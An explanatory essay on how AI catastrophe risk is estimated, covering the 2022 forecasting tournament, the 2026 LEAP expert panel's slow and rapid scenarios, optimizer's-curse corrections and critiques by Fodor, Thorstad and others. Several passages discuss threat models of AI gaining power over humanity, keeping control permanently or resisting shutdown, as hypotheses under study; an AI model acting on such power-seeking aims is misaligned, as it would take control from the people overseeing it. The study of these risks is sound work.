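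Even perfect data on AI progress would not test the other half of the estimate, which is how likely a catastrophe is once such systems exist. Counting outcomes can't settle that, because it would take about 100 independent tests to tell the AI experts' 3% from the superforecasters' 0.38% with any confidence, and humanity would not survive a failed test. If 100 independent dangers each had a 3% chance of causing extinction, there would be about a 5% chance that none of them did, compared with 68% if each had a 0.38% chance.

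More questions resolve in 2030. The two groups gave almost the same chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by then, so the result will barely show which group forecast better. They differed much more on whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

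## Asking again in 2026: a share that depends on how fast AI advances

The tournament's forecasters had to guess how fast AI would advance before judging how dangerous it would be, and on the questions that have resolved, both groups' guesses were far too slow. In a later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute specified the speed of progress instead. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, it asked a standing panel for the chance of a global catastrophe if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and the chance if it is rapid. The median expert attributed about 30% of the risk this century to AI in the slow case and 67% in the rapid one.

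### The panel and its scenarios

The institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and surveys it about once a month. It asked the catastrophe questions in the ninth wave. The panel had 339 experts, chosen as people policymakers would be likely to consult (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). About 40% were computer scientists, 35% worked in policy, 15% in industry and 10% in economics. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Turnout varies, but in the second wave 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public took part (LEAP, 2025, *Wave 2*).

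That is far more experts than the 30 or so behind the tournament's AI figures. However, LEAP has no group of specialists in nuclear weapons or disease, so its experts judge wars and pandemics from outside those fields when they estimate the risk from all causes. Their estimate of AI's share depends on that judgement too.

The institute's scenarios are long descriptions of what AI can do at the end of 2030. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, print all three in full. These are some of the main differences:

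| Area | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research | Good literature reviews, but rarely a new solution to a hard problem | Fast advances with human assistants, but no revolutions | Years of research done in months, weeks or days |
| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take a person 8 hours | Almost all that take up to 5 days | Better than every human freelancer |
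| Driving | No car can drive everywhere | Robotaxis go wherever a human driver can | Robotaxis are also 99.9% safer than human drivers |
| Household robots | Slow, and need some help | Load a dishwasher as fast as most people | Faster than most people in any home in the world |

An ability counts only if its computing cost is no more than a human professional would have earned in 2025 for the same time, and the AI is about as dependable as the professional. Companies or governments don't have to be using it.

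In 2025 the average expert gave a 23% chance that the rapid scenario would best match the world in 2030 and a 28% chance that the slow one would, leaving about half for the moderate one. A world that fell well short of the rapid scenario would still count as rapid if it were closer to that scenario than to the moderate one. A catastrophe forecast that assumes the full rapid scenario may therefore be too high for a world that only just counts as rapid.

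### The experts' medians

The catastrophe question used the same threshold as the 2022 tournament, the death of over a tenth of humanity within five years. The table shows the median expert's probability of AI causing such a catastrophe. The middle column, for which the experts assumed no particular scenario, comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

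| By the end of | Slow progress | No scenario assumed | Rapid progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | | 10% |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase by 2030 is more than twelvefold. The middle column has figures for two dates, and both lie about a quarter of the way from the slow estimate to the rapid one. This is close to the 23% chance that the experts gave the rapid scenario, so their separate answers are fairly consistent.

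The timing is more surprising, because in the rapid case half of the century's risk comes at least 20 years after machines have caught up with the best humans. The risk is about 0.2% a year until 2050 and 0.1% a year afterwards. The median expert evidently expects the danger from AI to last for decades rather than be settled within a few years. A budget that treats AI purely as a transition risk would miss much of the risk these experts expect.

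With rapid AI progress, the median estimate for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15%. The institute's 67% for AI is the median of the panelists' individual shares, and dividing the median for AI by the median for all causes (10 ÷ 15) gives the same figure. The two methods can give very different answers, so their agreement suggests that the 67% doesn't depend on the institute's choice of method.

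LEAP's results give a share for AI but no complete ranking, because they don't split the remaining risk between war, disease and other causes. With rapid progress, AI still ranks first, because its risk is greater than all the others combined. With slow progress, AI's risk is 2% and the other hazards together total a little under 5%. In 2022, nuclear war made up just over two-thirds of the non-AI catastrophe risk in both superforecasters' and domain experts' estimates. If that share also applies here, nuclear war is at about 3.2% and AI ranks second. When the two cases are weighted by their probability, AI overtakes nuclear war once the chance of rapid progress passes about 15%.

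All of these figures count only deaths, so they leave out any existential risk from lasting authoritarian rule. The panel also forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040, by the Economist Intelligence Unit's classification. China and Russia already are. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would join them, though that would be far short of a permanent tyranny.

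### The panelists' reasons

Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it gives governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether an AI disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and frighten governments into adopting protective rules.

Other answers in the same survey bear on that hope. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Panelists most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. If such an event happens, the experts gave a one in four chance that it would come by 2031, which makes the overall chance by then about 15%. AI could therefore reach the rapid scenario before a disaster has frightened governments, although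 rapid progress would probably bring the first disasters forward too. An event with 50 deaths might also be too small to change much.

Governments may restrict AI before a disaster happens. The experts gave an even chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute did not count this as such a restriction because both models had already been released.

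Panelists who gave AI a large share of the total risk argued that it was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Those who gave it a smaller share rejected this and treated the main non-AI routes as large risks in their own right.

The entanglement argument is partly about labels, because by 2080 AI may be involved in a nuclear war, as radio would be, without having made the war more likely. But between the slow and rapid cases, the total risk rose by about 8 points, as much as AI's own figure did. If panelists had only relabeled existing risks as AI risks, the total would have stayed the same, so the experts seem to have meant that rapid AI adds danger. Their answers also leave about 5% for catastrophes without AI, which could include a natural pandemic or a war that begins with a false alarm.

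People still disagree about AI's effects when they assume a given scenario. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked economists, AI company staff and others about the economy under the same three scenarios. Respondents disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do than about how soon it would arrive. Similarly, in the tournament, assuming a common date for human-level AI closed only about a third of the gap between superforecasters' and AI experts' estimates of extinction risk.

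### Why the change since 2022 is not a trend

In 2022, superforecasters put AI's share of the total risk of global catastrophe at about 24%, and domain experts put it at 60%. These figures aren't directly comparable with LEAP's slightly higher 30% and 67%, because the 2022 forecasters assumed no scenario for how fast AI would advance. The nearest equivalent in 2026 would be a share somewhere between LEAP's two figures.

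The tournament and LEAP also surveyed different people. The tournament's 60% is the AI specialists' 12% divided by the 20% total from experts in every field. If the AI specialists were more worried than the other experts about catastrophe in general, their own total was higher than 20% and their share was lower than 60%. The tournament's participants also debated in teams for months, while LEAP's experts typically spent 44 minutes on each of the early surveys.

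A share can also move in the opposite direction from the risk. The 2022 AI specialists put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, more than LEAP's experts gave even with rapid progress. AI's share is higher in LEAP's rapid case only because the total is lower, at 15% instead of 20%. The 2022 and 2026 estimates for 2030 are nearly the same, at 0.35% and 0.3%, but the later forecast covers four and a half years instead of eight, so the implied risk per year is about one and a half times as high.

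Asking the same people the same question repeatedly would show a trend more clearly, and LEAP has begun to do this for some questions. The Forecasting Research Institute has also automated repeated forecasting with its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a dashboard on which leading AI models forecast catastrophic risks every week, including under scenarios where AI advances faster or slower than expected. However, the forecasts could shift because the models changed, not because the world did. The models also research each question on the web, where they can find the LEAP medians, so their agreement with the panel would not be independent support.

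### Which scenario events are nearer to

Progress since the panel began has been much faster than its experts forecast. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a mathematics doctoral student several days. The writer Benjamin Todd reported in October 2026 that models had reached 94% by September. The experts also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. Six of these seven famous mathematics problems were then open. In November 2026, a proof produced with AI settled one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

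The panel's more recent forecasts have been no more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked panelists to predict the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. By December the strongest models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

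Mathematics no longer fits the slow scenario, in which AI only rarely finds new solutions to hard problems, and some recent work there is closer to the rapid scenario. On the tests in the table, software is between the slow and moderate scenarios and improving quickly. Driving still seems to fit the slow scenario. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure, according to Fortune. Overall, AI in late 2026 is already closest to the moderate scenario for 2030, and the rapid scenario is considerably more likely than the 23% the experts gave it.

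Treating the future as a mixture of the slow and rapid cases gives a rough estimate of the effect on AI's share. In the slow case, dividing AI's 2% by its 30% share gives a total of about 6.7%.

| Chance of rapid progress | AI catastrophe by 2100 | Any catastrophe by 2100 | AI's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 2% | 6.7% | 30% |
| 25% | 4% | 8.8% | 46% |
| 50% | 6% | 10.8% | 55% |
| 75% | 8% | 12.9% | 62% |
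| 100% | 10% | 15% | 67% |

AI's share of the total risk rises fastest when the probability of rapid progress is low. This is because total risk is more than twice as high with rapid progress as without it, so the rapid case affects the share more than its probability alone would suggest. At even odds of rapid progress, AI accounts for more than half of the total. Going from even odds to certainty raises AI risk from 6% to 10% but adds only 12 points to AI's share.

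The scenarios assume that AI's thinking and physical skills advance together, but so far they have not. This could affect the risk of mass death, because an AI that is very good at research could help someone design a pathogen without any robots, but an AI could not do without people unless machines ran the power stations and factories. If AI's research ability in 2030 matched the rapid scenario but robots matched the slow one, the outcome would fit neither of the cases for which the institute published catastrophe forecasts.

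## Correcting for the errors that ranking creates

Every figure in a risk budget contains some error, and ranking the figures by size adds a bias. A hazard can top the list because it is dangerous or because somebody overestimated it, and often for both reasons. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse*. Anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect its true value to be lower than that estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased.

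Suppose two hazards each have a true probability of 1%, and each is independently estimated at either 0.5% or 1.5%, with equal chances. Each estimate is right on average. But the higher of the two is 1.5% in three cases out of four and 0.5% in the fourth, so it averages 1.25%. Someone who reports only the top-ranked hazard will overstate its probability by a quarter on average.

The bias grows as the list gets longer. In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, three options are all truly worth zero and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of one. The option with the highest estimate then appears to be worth 0.85 on average. With 30 options, it would appear to be worth about 2. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed in a correction to their simulations that the bias shrinks when the true values lie far apart, because errors then seldom change the order.

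For AI, it matters more that some estimates have larger errors than others. Suppose nuclear war and AI each have a true risk of 1%. A budget lists nuclear war at exactly 1%, but its estimate for AI is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. Whenever AI ranks first, its estimate is ten times too high. A commenter on the forum essay *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* cites research by Denrell and Liu (2012) showing that when some estimates are much less reliable than others, the top item can predictably be the wrong choice.

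Smith and Winkler propose averaging each estimate with a prior, which is what one would have guessed before studying that option. The weight on the estimate is 1 ÷ (1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true values)²). The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, applies this to invented charities whose true effects have a spread of about 100 lives per million dollars. If the errors have a spread of 50 lives, the weight is 0.8, so an estimate of 250 lives falls to 200. If their spread is 200 lives, the weight is 0.2 and the estimate falls to 50.

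### A simulated ranking of 100 threats

In June 2026 the same blogger applied the idea to existential risk in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*. The simulation draws the probabilities of 100 threats at random from a power law with an exponent of 2 and a minimum of one in ten million. Under this distribution, one threat in ten has a probability above one in a million, one in 100 has a probability above one in 100,000, and so on.

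An imaginary researcher then estimates each threat's chance of destroying humanity, with a typical error of a factor of 100 in either direction. About two-thirds of the estimates are at least that close to the truth. The researcher sorts the estimates and reports the highest. In one run, the estimate for the top threat was 6.64%, but its true chance was 0.00002%. Over thousands of runs, the researcher overestimated the top threat by a median factor of about 60,000.

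The overestimate depended heavily on the settings. It was a factor of about 1,000 with ten threats instead of 100, and about a million with 1,000 threats. Each extra order of magnitude of error multiplied it by roughly 100. Even a researcher who underestimated threats by a factor of 1,000 on average still overestimated the top one about tenfold.

Another version of the simulation has 50 "grounded" threats with a typical error of one order of magnitude and 50 "speculative" ones with a typical error of two, all drawn from the same power law. In the median run, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one, but the grounded threat was actually four times as dangerous as the speculative one. titotal points out that Ord rates AI only 100 times as high as nuclear war. Someone who shared Ord's estimates but thought the AI figure was much less certain could therefore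 reasonably rank nuclear war first.

### How far to lower an estimate

The size of the correction follows from a short calculation. Let z be the estimate and y the true probability, both written as powers of ten, so that 10% is −1 and 0.1% is −3. Let s be the typical error on the same scale. A power law with exponent 2 makes threats ten times rarer with each step up in y. The errors follow a bell curve around the truth. Multiplying the two gives a new bell curve for the true probability, with its centre at

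y = z − 2.3 × s²

The 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10. The rule leaves out the floor, which matters only when the correction is very large. Geneticists use a general version of the rule, Tweedie's formula, to correct the strongest results in a search for genes linked to disease. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* explains that they don't need to assume a prior, because they can work out the correction from the spread of all their results. Ord's table has only eleven lines, too few for that, so the power law has to come from another source.

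If the typical error is Ord's factor of three, s is 0.48 and the formula lowers each estimate by a factor of about 3.3. If the typical error is one order of magnitude, the formula lowers each estimate by a factor of 200. With two orders of magnitude, the factor is more than a billion, which in practice puts the estimate at about the floor.

The table applies this to Ord's 10% estimate for AI, with nuclear war at 0.1% and a factor-of-three error throughout. The last column gives the average of the bell curve rather than its median.

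| Hazard | Typical error | Middle value after correction | Average after correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear war, 0.1% | factor of 3 | 0.03% | 0.055% |
| AI, 10% | factor of 3 | 3% | 5.5% |
| AI, 10% | factor of 5 | 0.75% | 2.7% |
| AI, 10% | factor of 10 | 0.05% | 0.7% |
| AI, 10% | factor of 20 | 0.001% | 0.1% |

Using medians, nuclear war overtakes AI once the error in the AI estimate exceeds about 1.05 orders of magnitude, a factor of 11. Using averages, the order reverses only when the error reaches about 1.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of 25. The averages are higher because a small chance that the risk is very large pulls them up, and they are the better guide to action. For example, if there is a 1% chance that a risk is 50% and a 99% chance that it is nearly zero, the overall risk is about 0.5%, although the median is close to zero.

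The 2022 tournament gives some idea of how large the error might be. The middle half of the AI experts' answers on extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. If those answers formed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, one expert's typical error would be about 1.25 orders of magnitude. If the 30 or so experts' errors were independent, the error in their median would be about 0.3 orders of magnitude. The experts shared sources and colleagues, so the true figure is probably between 0.3 and 1.25, and the spread would not reveal an error that all of them made. The reversal point for medians lies within that range, and the one for averages lies above it.

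### Objections to the power law

titotal chose a power law because earthquakes, war deaths, terrorist attacks and asteroid impacts all roughly follow one, usually with an exponent between 2 and 3, and calls this the step most likely to be wrong. Those patterns compare large and small events of one kind, such as wars, whereas a risk budget compares different kinds of hazard. A commenter offered some support from American causes of death, where a few causes account for large shares and very many for tiny ones.

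The result depends largely on the exponent. With an exponent of 3, the middle values for AI and nuclear war swap order at an error of only a factor of 6.5. With 1.5, they swap at a factor of 25, and the average doesn't change, so AI stays 100 times as high as nuclear war however uncertain its estimate is. Ord's list doesn't resemble a power law with an exponent of 2, which would put ten times as many threats between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%. He has three in the lower band and four in the upper one. However, a published table leaves out most of the threats that its author considered and dismissed, which would be at the bottom of the list.

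Another commenter thought the simulation's settings explained the whole result, since the true risks typically spanned a factor of about 100 while the estimates ranged over eight orders of magnitude or more. The blogger replied with a run in which the true risks spanned seven orders of magnitude and the typical error was 1.5, and the median overestimate was still more than 100-fold.

These settings also assume that serious threats are very rare. The chance that a list of 100 threats includes at least one with a true probability of 0.1% or more is about 1%, and the chance that it includes one of 10% or more is about 1 in 10,000. That assumption is almost enough, without the optimizer's curse, to imply that Ord's figure for AI is much too high.

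### Whether AI is a random draw

The correction treats AI as one item on a long list of possible threats. Jack_S, a commenter on titotal's post, argued that people identified AI as a danger before anyone ranked hazards, and that researchers from separate intellectual traditions, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Chinese academics, reasoned their way to similar worries. On this view, AI should be compared with other technologies that could outthink humans, and there are none.

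The blogger answers that people ask for estimates of AI risk rather than supervolcano risk because others have already ranked AI highly, so the selection happened earlier. Early enthusiasts have changed their minds about the top threat before. In 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety research, expected a war with nanotechnology by 2015 and considered it the greatest danger. Bostrom's 2002 catalogue also put nanotechnology first, but Ord's 2020 table puts it under "other". The optimizer's curse would predict such a fall for a top threat, though this is a single case, and people may simply have learned more about nanotechnology.

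Another difficulty is that lowering one probability raises others. The commenter Daniel Friedrich listed several futures with advanced AI, including dictatorship and a stall in development, and asked which should gain the probability taken from extinction. He thought many readers would assign it to AI turning out to be extremely hard to build, but that would be a confident prediction against the current trend. The power law applies to threats in general and doesn't indicate what would happen instead.

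### Shared errors and closer study

The simulation treats the researcher's errors as independent from one threat to the next. As titotal accepts, errors shared across threats weaken the curse, because they move the estimates together without changing their order. Some errors in a risk budget are probably shared, such as a misjudgement of how well governments cope in a crisis. Others affect only AI, such as a mistake about whether a machine would resist shutdown.

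Closer study of the top items can also reduce the error. GiveWell, which recommends charities based on evidence, told critics that its scrutiny of leading candidates already offsets much of this error. It also multiplies its estimate for deworming children by 0.13 because the evidence comes largely from a single experiment. No comparable experiment exists for extinction, and titotal notes that months of debate in the 2022 tournament changed few minds. Even if debate cut a 50,000-fold overestimate by a factor of 100, the estimate would still be 500 times too high.

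Evidence can reduce some of the uncertainty in the AI estimate, however. Suppose the two probabilities behind Ord's figure, for AI's arrival and for loss of control, each had an independent error of a factor of three. The squared errors add, so the formula would lower the product about 11-fold. Recent progress has removed much of the doubt about arrival. If only the error about loss of control remained, the formula would lower the product only about 3.3-fold.

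A biased ranking can still help people choose where to work. The commenter MaxReith noted that when all the estimates are equally uncertain, the threat with the highest estimate is still the best one to pick, although its estimate is probably too high. A lower-ranked, better-understood threat can be the better choice only when some estimates are more uncertain than others. Jack_S added that a very uncertain estimate at the top of the list is a good reason to study that threat, because the findings could change what many other people work on.

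### Authors who read one another

Published budgets also resemble one another because the people who make them read each other's work, as Aird warned of his database. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal describes how this could spread a mistake. Suppose a respected researcher puts the risk from a new threat at 5%. Others start from that number when they make their own estimates, and 5% comes to look moderate. If the first figure had been 0.1%, that might have become the norm instead.

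Psychologists call this anchoring. In one experiment, people who had just seen a roulette wheel stop on a high number gave higher estimates of how many African countries belong to the United Nations. Anchoring may also explain part of the millionfold difference between the public's answers in percentages and in odds, because people asked for odds were first given examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning (a 1-in-300,000 chance).

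Agreement between estimates is weaker evidence when their errors are correlated. If n equally reliable estimates have errors with a correlation of ρ, they carry as much information as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, eight estimates carry as much information as about 1.8 independent ones, so Aird's eight estimates of total risk may amount to only about two separate opinions.

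Researchers also reuse published estimates in later work. Growiec and Prettner take the estimates for their economic scenarios from a list on the website of PauseAI, a campaign to halt AI development. They found no expert estimates for the individual steps in their model, so they made rough guesses. AI models have absorbed published estimates too. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered a question from a survey of AI researchers. Their median answer was 10.0%, the same as Ord's figure, and the middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 100%. The models probably learned from much of the same writing, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond that writing.

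### Splitting one hazard more finely than another

A hazard's rank can depend on how finely a budget divides it. Splitting a hazard into alternative routes tends to raise its total estimate, because people rarely give very small answers. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and puts the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years at 5%, thinking a lower figure would be overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, some 700 times lower. Someone who never goes below 1% would give a hazard 1% as a single line, but a total of 10% if it were split into ten routes.

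Splitting a risk into steps that must all happen tends to lower the estimate. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, assuming he had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. Trump won the nomination, and Silver later accepted that his estimate had been far too low. The stages were probably linked, since a candidate strong enough to pass one was likely to pass the next.

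In a forum comment, Jenner makes the same complaint about Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, which multiplies the chances of several required steps. Six steps at 80% each multiply to 26%, but the combined chance would be 80% if passing the first step made the rest certain. A budget that splits AI into required steps and disease into alternative routes would tend to put AI too low relative to disease, and the reverse would put AI too high. Using the same kind of breakdown for every hazard makes the comparison fairer, even if the figures are still wrong.

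### The case against using the numbers at all

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past events or by reasoning from a dependable theory. Scientists can do both for asteroids. They count small impacts to estimate how often large ones occur, and use data from nuclear tests to work out how much dust would ruin harvests. Narayanan and Kapoor find neither similar past events nor a dependable theory for extinction caused by AI, so its probability rests on personal judgement.

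A good track record can't justify that judgement, because scoring rules barely penalise exaggerating rare risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know every true probability, but one never reports less than 1%. Telling them apart reliably would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule and about a trillion with another. The opposite mistake is penalised heavily, since under the first rule a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens can never recover. An unsure forecaster therefore has a reason to choose the high end of their range.

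They add that people who worry about AI are more likely to join the field or take up forecasting, and that the tournament's published medians could become anchors. In any later contest that rewards people for predicting one another's answers, those medians would be the obvious starting point, so the estimates might converge without any new evidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasts of existential risk as research, but they think a government that restricts people's freedom, such as by limiting the open release of AI models, owes the public reasons that don't rest on a guess. Officials can also misread the numbers. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, for example, described her own 15% estimate as optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather governments chose policies that help across a range of risk levels, including a negligible one.

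One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in Narayanan and Kapoor's other claim, that restrictions are unnecessary or would make matters worse. Policies should then be worth having whether the risk is high or negligible. Hickman (2024), a product manager at Metaculus at the time, argued in her reply, *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, that stating beliefs as probabilities makes people accountable for them and complements other tools such as scenario planning.

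Later results support parts of both positions. As Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted, the 2025 check on the tournament did not show whose long-range figures to trust. But they had also expected forecasts of AI milestones to be more useful than forecasts of extinction, and the tournament's milestone forecasts turned out far too low. They had given more attention to possible overestimates than to underestimates because they think people who want restrictions bear the burden of proof.

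If they are right, a budget can give AI only a range as wide as Pamlin and Armstrong's 0–10%, not a single figure.

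## Whether AI is placed too high or too low

Statistical corrections treat the AI estimate as one uncertain number among many. Other critics object to the estimate because of what they think AI can and can't do. They claim that an AI catastrophe is less probable than the risk budgets suggest, that the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for war or disease, and that other problems are more urgent. These claims are easy to confuse, but only the first would directly change the AI estimate in a risk budget.

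Many people in the field think the catastrophic risks of AI are overstated but still deserve concern. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers. Of these, 43% agreed that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks of AI, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The least worried respondents also knew the least about AI safety concepts. Field thinks better explanation would help, but the pattern could also exist because people who already worry have more reason to learn the vocabulary. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied.

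### Fodor's chain of steps

In a 2020 reply to Ord, James Fodor multiplied the probabilities of four steps and estimated the existential risk from AI at 0.05%, 200 times lower than Ord's figure. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, answered in the comments with his own numbers.

| Step | Fodor | Shah |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People build AI that outperforms humans at almost everything within a century | 50% | 80% |
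| It gains enough power to dominate humanity | 10% | 5% |
| It has a reason to do so | 10% | 30% |
| It causes extinction or keeps control permanently | 10% | 99% |
| Product | 0.05% | 1.2% |

Fodor doubted that intelligence alone brings power, because humans came to dominate other species by cooperating and building on what earlier generations had learned. Hitler and Stalin took over existing institutions by winning loyalty and spreading fear, which he thought an AI without a body would find hard. He also thought Ord had assumed an AI that tries to maximise a reward, whereas humans often settle for a good enough outcome. He expected a superintelligent agent's goals to change over time, so a bad outcome for humanity might not last. Shah accepted that the goals could change, but gave less than a 1% chance that the change would free anyone.

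The figures in Shah's column are for a single AI acting alone, which he thought unlikely. He preferred to estimate the chance that a large share of the world's AI systems would want power and could take it together, which he put at about 10%. That raised his total to 8%, about 160 times Fodor's. Their different views on whether such AI will arrive account for a factor of only 1.6. The rest of the gap comes about equally from their views on whether AI would take power and whether it would keep it.

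Researchers in the thread also disagreed about motive. Shah argued that an AI that perfectly maximised a fixed objective would almost certainly cause a catastrophe, so researchers need a better reason for confidence than that their methods are imperfect. Another replied that nobody trains anything close to a perfect maximiser. He compared the argument to opposing bigger bombs because a big enough one would collapse into a black hole.

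Progress since 2020 has undermined Fodor's doubts about whether such AI will arrive. He wrote that deep learning systems each handled one task, generalised badly and needed a clear score to learn from, but language models have since overcome most of those limits. He also doubted that an AI without a body could win people over. Shah replied at the time that it could deal with people through a screen, as much of the world was doing during the Covid pandemic. If such AI were certain to arrive, Fodor's estimate would double to 0.1%, the same as Ord's figure for nuclear war. But nobody has evidence about whether an AI that seized power would keep it, so the 10% estimate for that is as open to dispute as it was in 2020.

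Fodor cut Ord's figure for engineered pandemics much further, from 3.3% to 0.0002%. He gave a 1% chance that a pathogen capable of causing extinction could exist. The Zaire strain of Ebola kills about 90% of the people it infects, but a pathogen would have to kill more than 99.9999% of humanity to leave fewer than 7,000 people. He gave a 10% chance that making such a pathogen becomes feasible within a century, a 20% chance that somebody makes and releases it, a 10% chance that public health measures fail, and a 10% chance that medicine fails.

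Some of Fodor's reasons are practical. An untested germ probably wouldn't work as designed, and testing it on many people would attract attention. A state couldn't easily use one as a deterrent either, because proving it had the germ would help rivals prepare a defence. Ord cites an experiment that made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, but Fodor points out that none of the ferrets infected that way died.

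The steps are probably less independent than Fodor assumes when he multiplies their probabilities. A disease that spread too fast for quarantine might also spread too fast for a vaccine. If quarantine and vaccines always failed together, his figure would rise tenfold to 0.002%, still 25 times lower than his figure for AI.

If Fodor's two numbers replaced Ord's and the rest of the table stayed the same, AI would rank below nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, each at 0.1%. But Fodor did not examine those hazards. Multiplying the probabilities of a chain of required steps would probably lower their figures too, so his essay supports a lower estimate for AI better than a lower rank.

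### How fast AI could improve itself

Some people rate the risk from AI highly because they expect a system that can redesign itself to improve faster with every round, leaving no time to correct mistakes. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that the evidence for this is too weak. He grants that AI may approach human intelligence and questions only the growth that follows. The hypothesis requires growth to keep accelerating until AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models, AI's intelligence grows a thousandfold in less than 18 months, which would take 20 years if it doubled every two years.

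Thorstad points out that fast growth often slows down. A well-known 1960 model extended the trend in world population and projected an infinite population by 2026. He also argues that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Chip makers doubled hardware capacity about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but each researcher's contribution fell 18-fold.

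The chip figures also support a reply. An 18-fold fall over 43 years means the industry had to double its research effort about every ten years to keep the same pace. Companies can't train human engineers much faster than that, but they might be able to double the number of AI researchers every year or two by buying more chips and making the software more efficient. Progress would then speed up if the supply of research grew faster than the problems got harder. Thorstad acknowledges in a footnote that his argument is about how much a fixed amount of research achieves, not about how much research AI could supply.

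In an October 2025 interview for Into AI Safety, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Thorstad accepts that other researchers' models lead to different conclusions. He objects to people who defend a "weak" version of the singularity hypothesis, without accelerating growth, as though it were what they had always meant. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes the middle position that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but self-improvement could still change what AI can do quickly enough to matter for safety.

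Recent progress favours the middle position. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that the leading systems became much better at speeding up AI research within a year. This supports the reply to Thorstad about the supply of research. It doesn't answer his point that a burst of growth may not last, because the hypothesis requires rapid growth to continue for much longer than a year.

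Thorstad also disputes the argument that, because power helps with almost any goal, AI would seek power whatever its goals. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* argues that mathematical attempts to prove this don't establish a strong enough version of the claim. An agent could find resources useful without trying to take them from everybody else permanently.

If Thorstad is right on both counts, the AI estimate should be lower but not zero, because a slow loss of human influence would require neither a sudden jump in intelligence nor an AI that seeks power. His blog series *Exaggerating the Risks* also criticises estimates for climate change and engineered disease, so it's not clear that accepting his views would move AI out of first place.

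### LeCun's comparison with nuclear war

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* quotes Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, as saying that AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

LeCun's statement may not contradict the usual ranking, because a nuclear holocaust and "doom" may be different outcomes. A nuclear holocaust could kill billions and leave billions alive, while "doom" usually means extinction or permanent loss of control. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity a 4% chance by 2100, about ten times their figure for extinction caused by AI. They could agree with LeCun's statement and still rank AI first for extinction.

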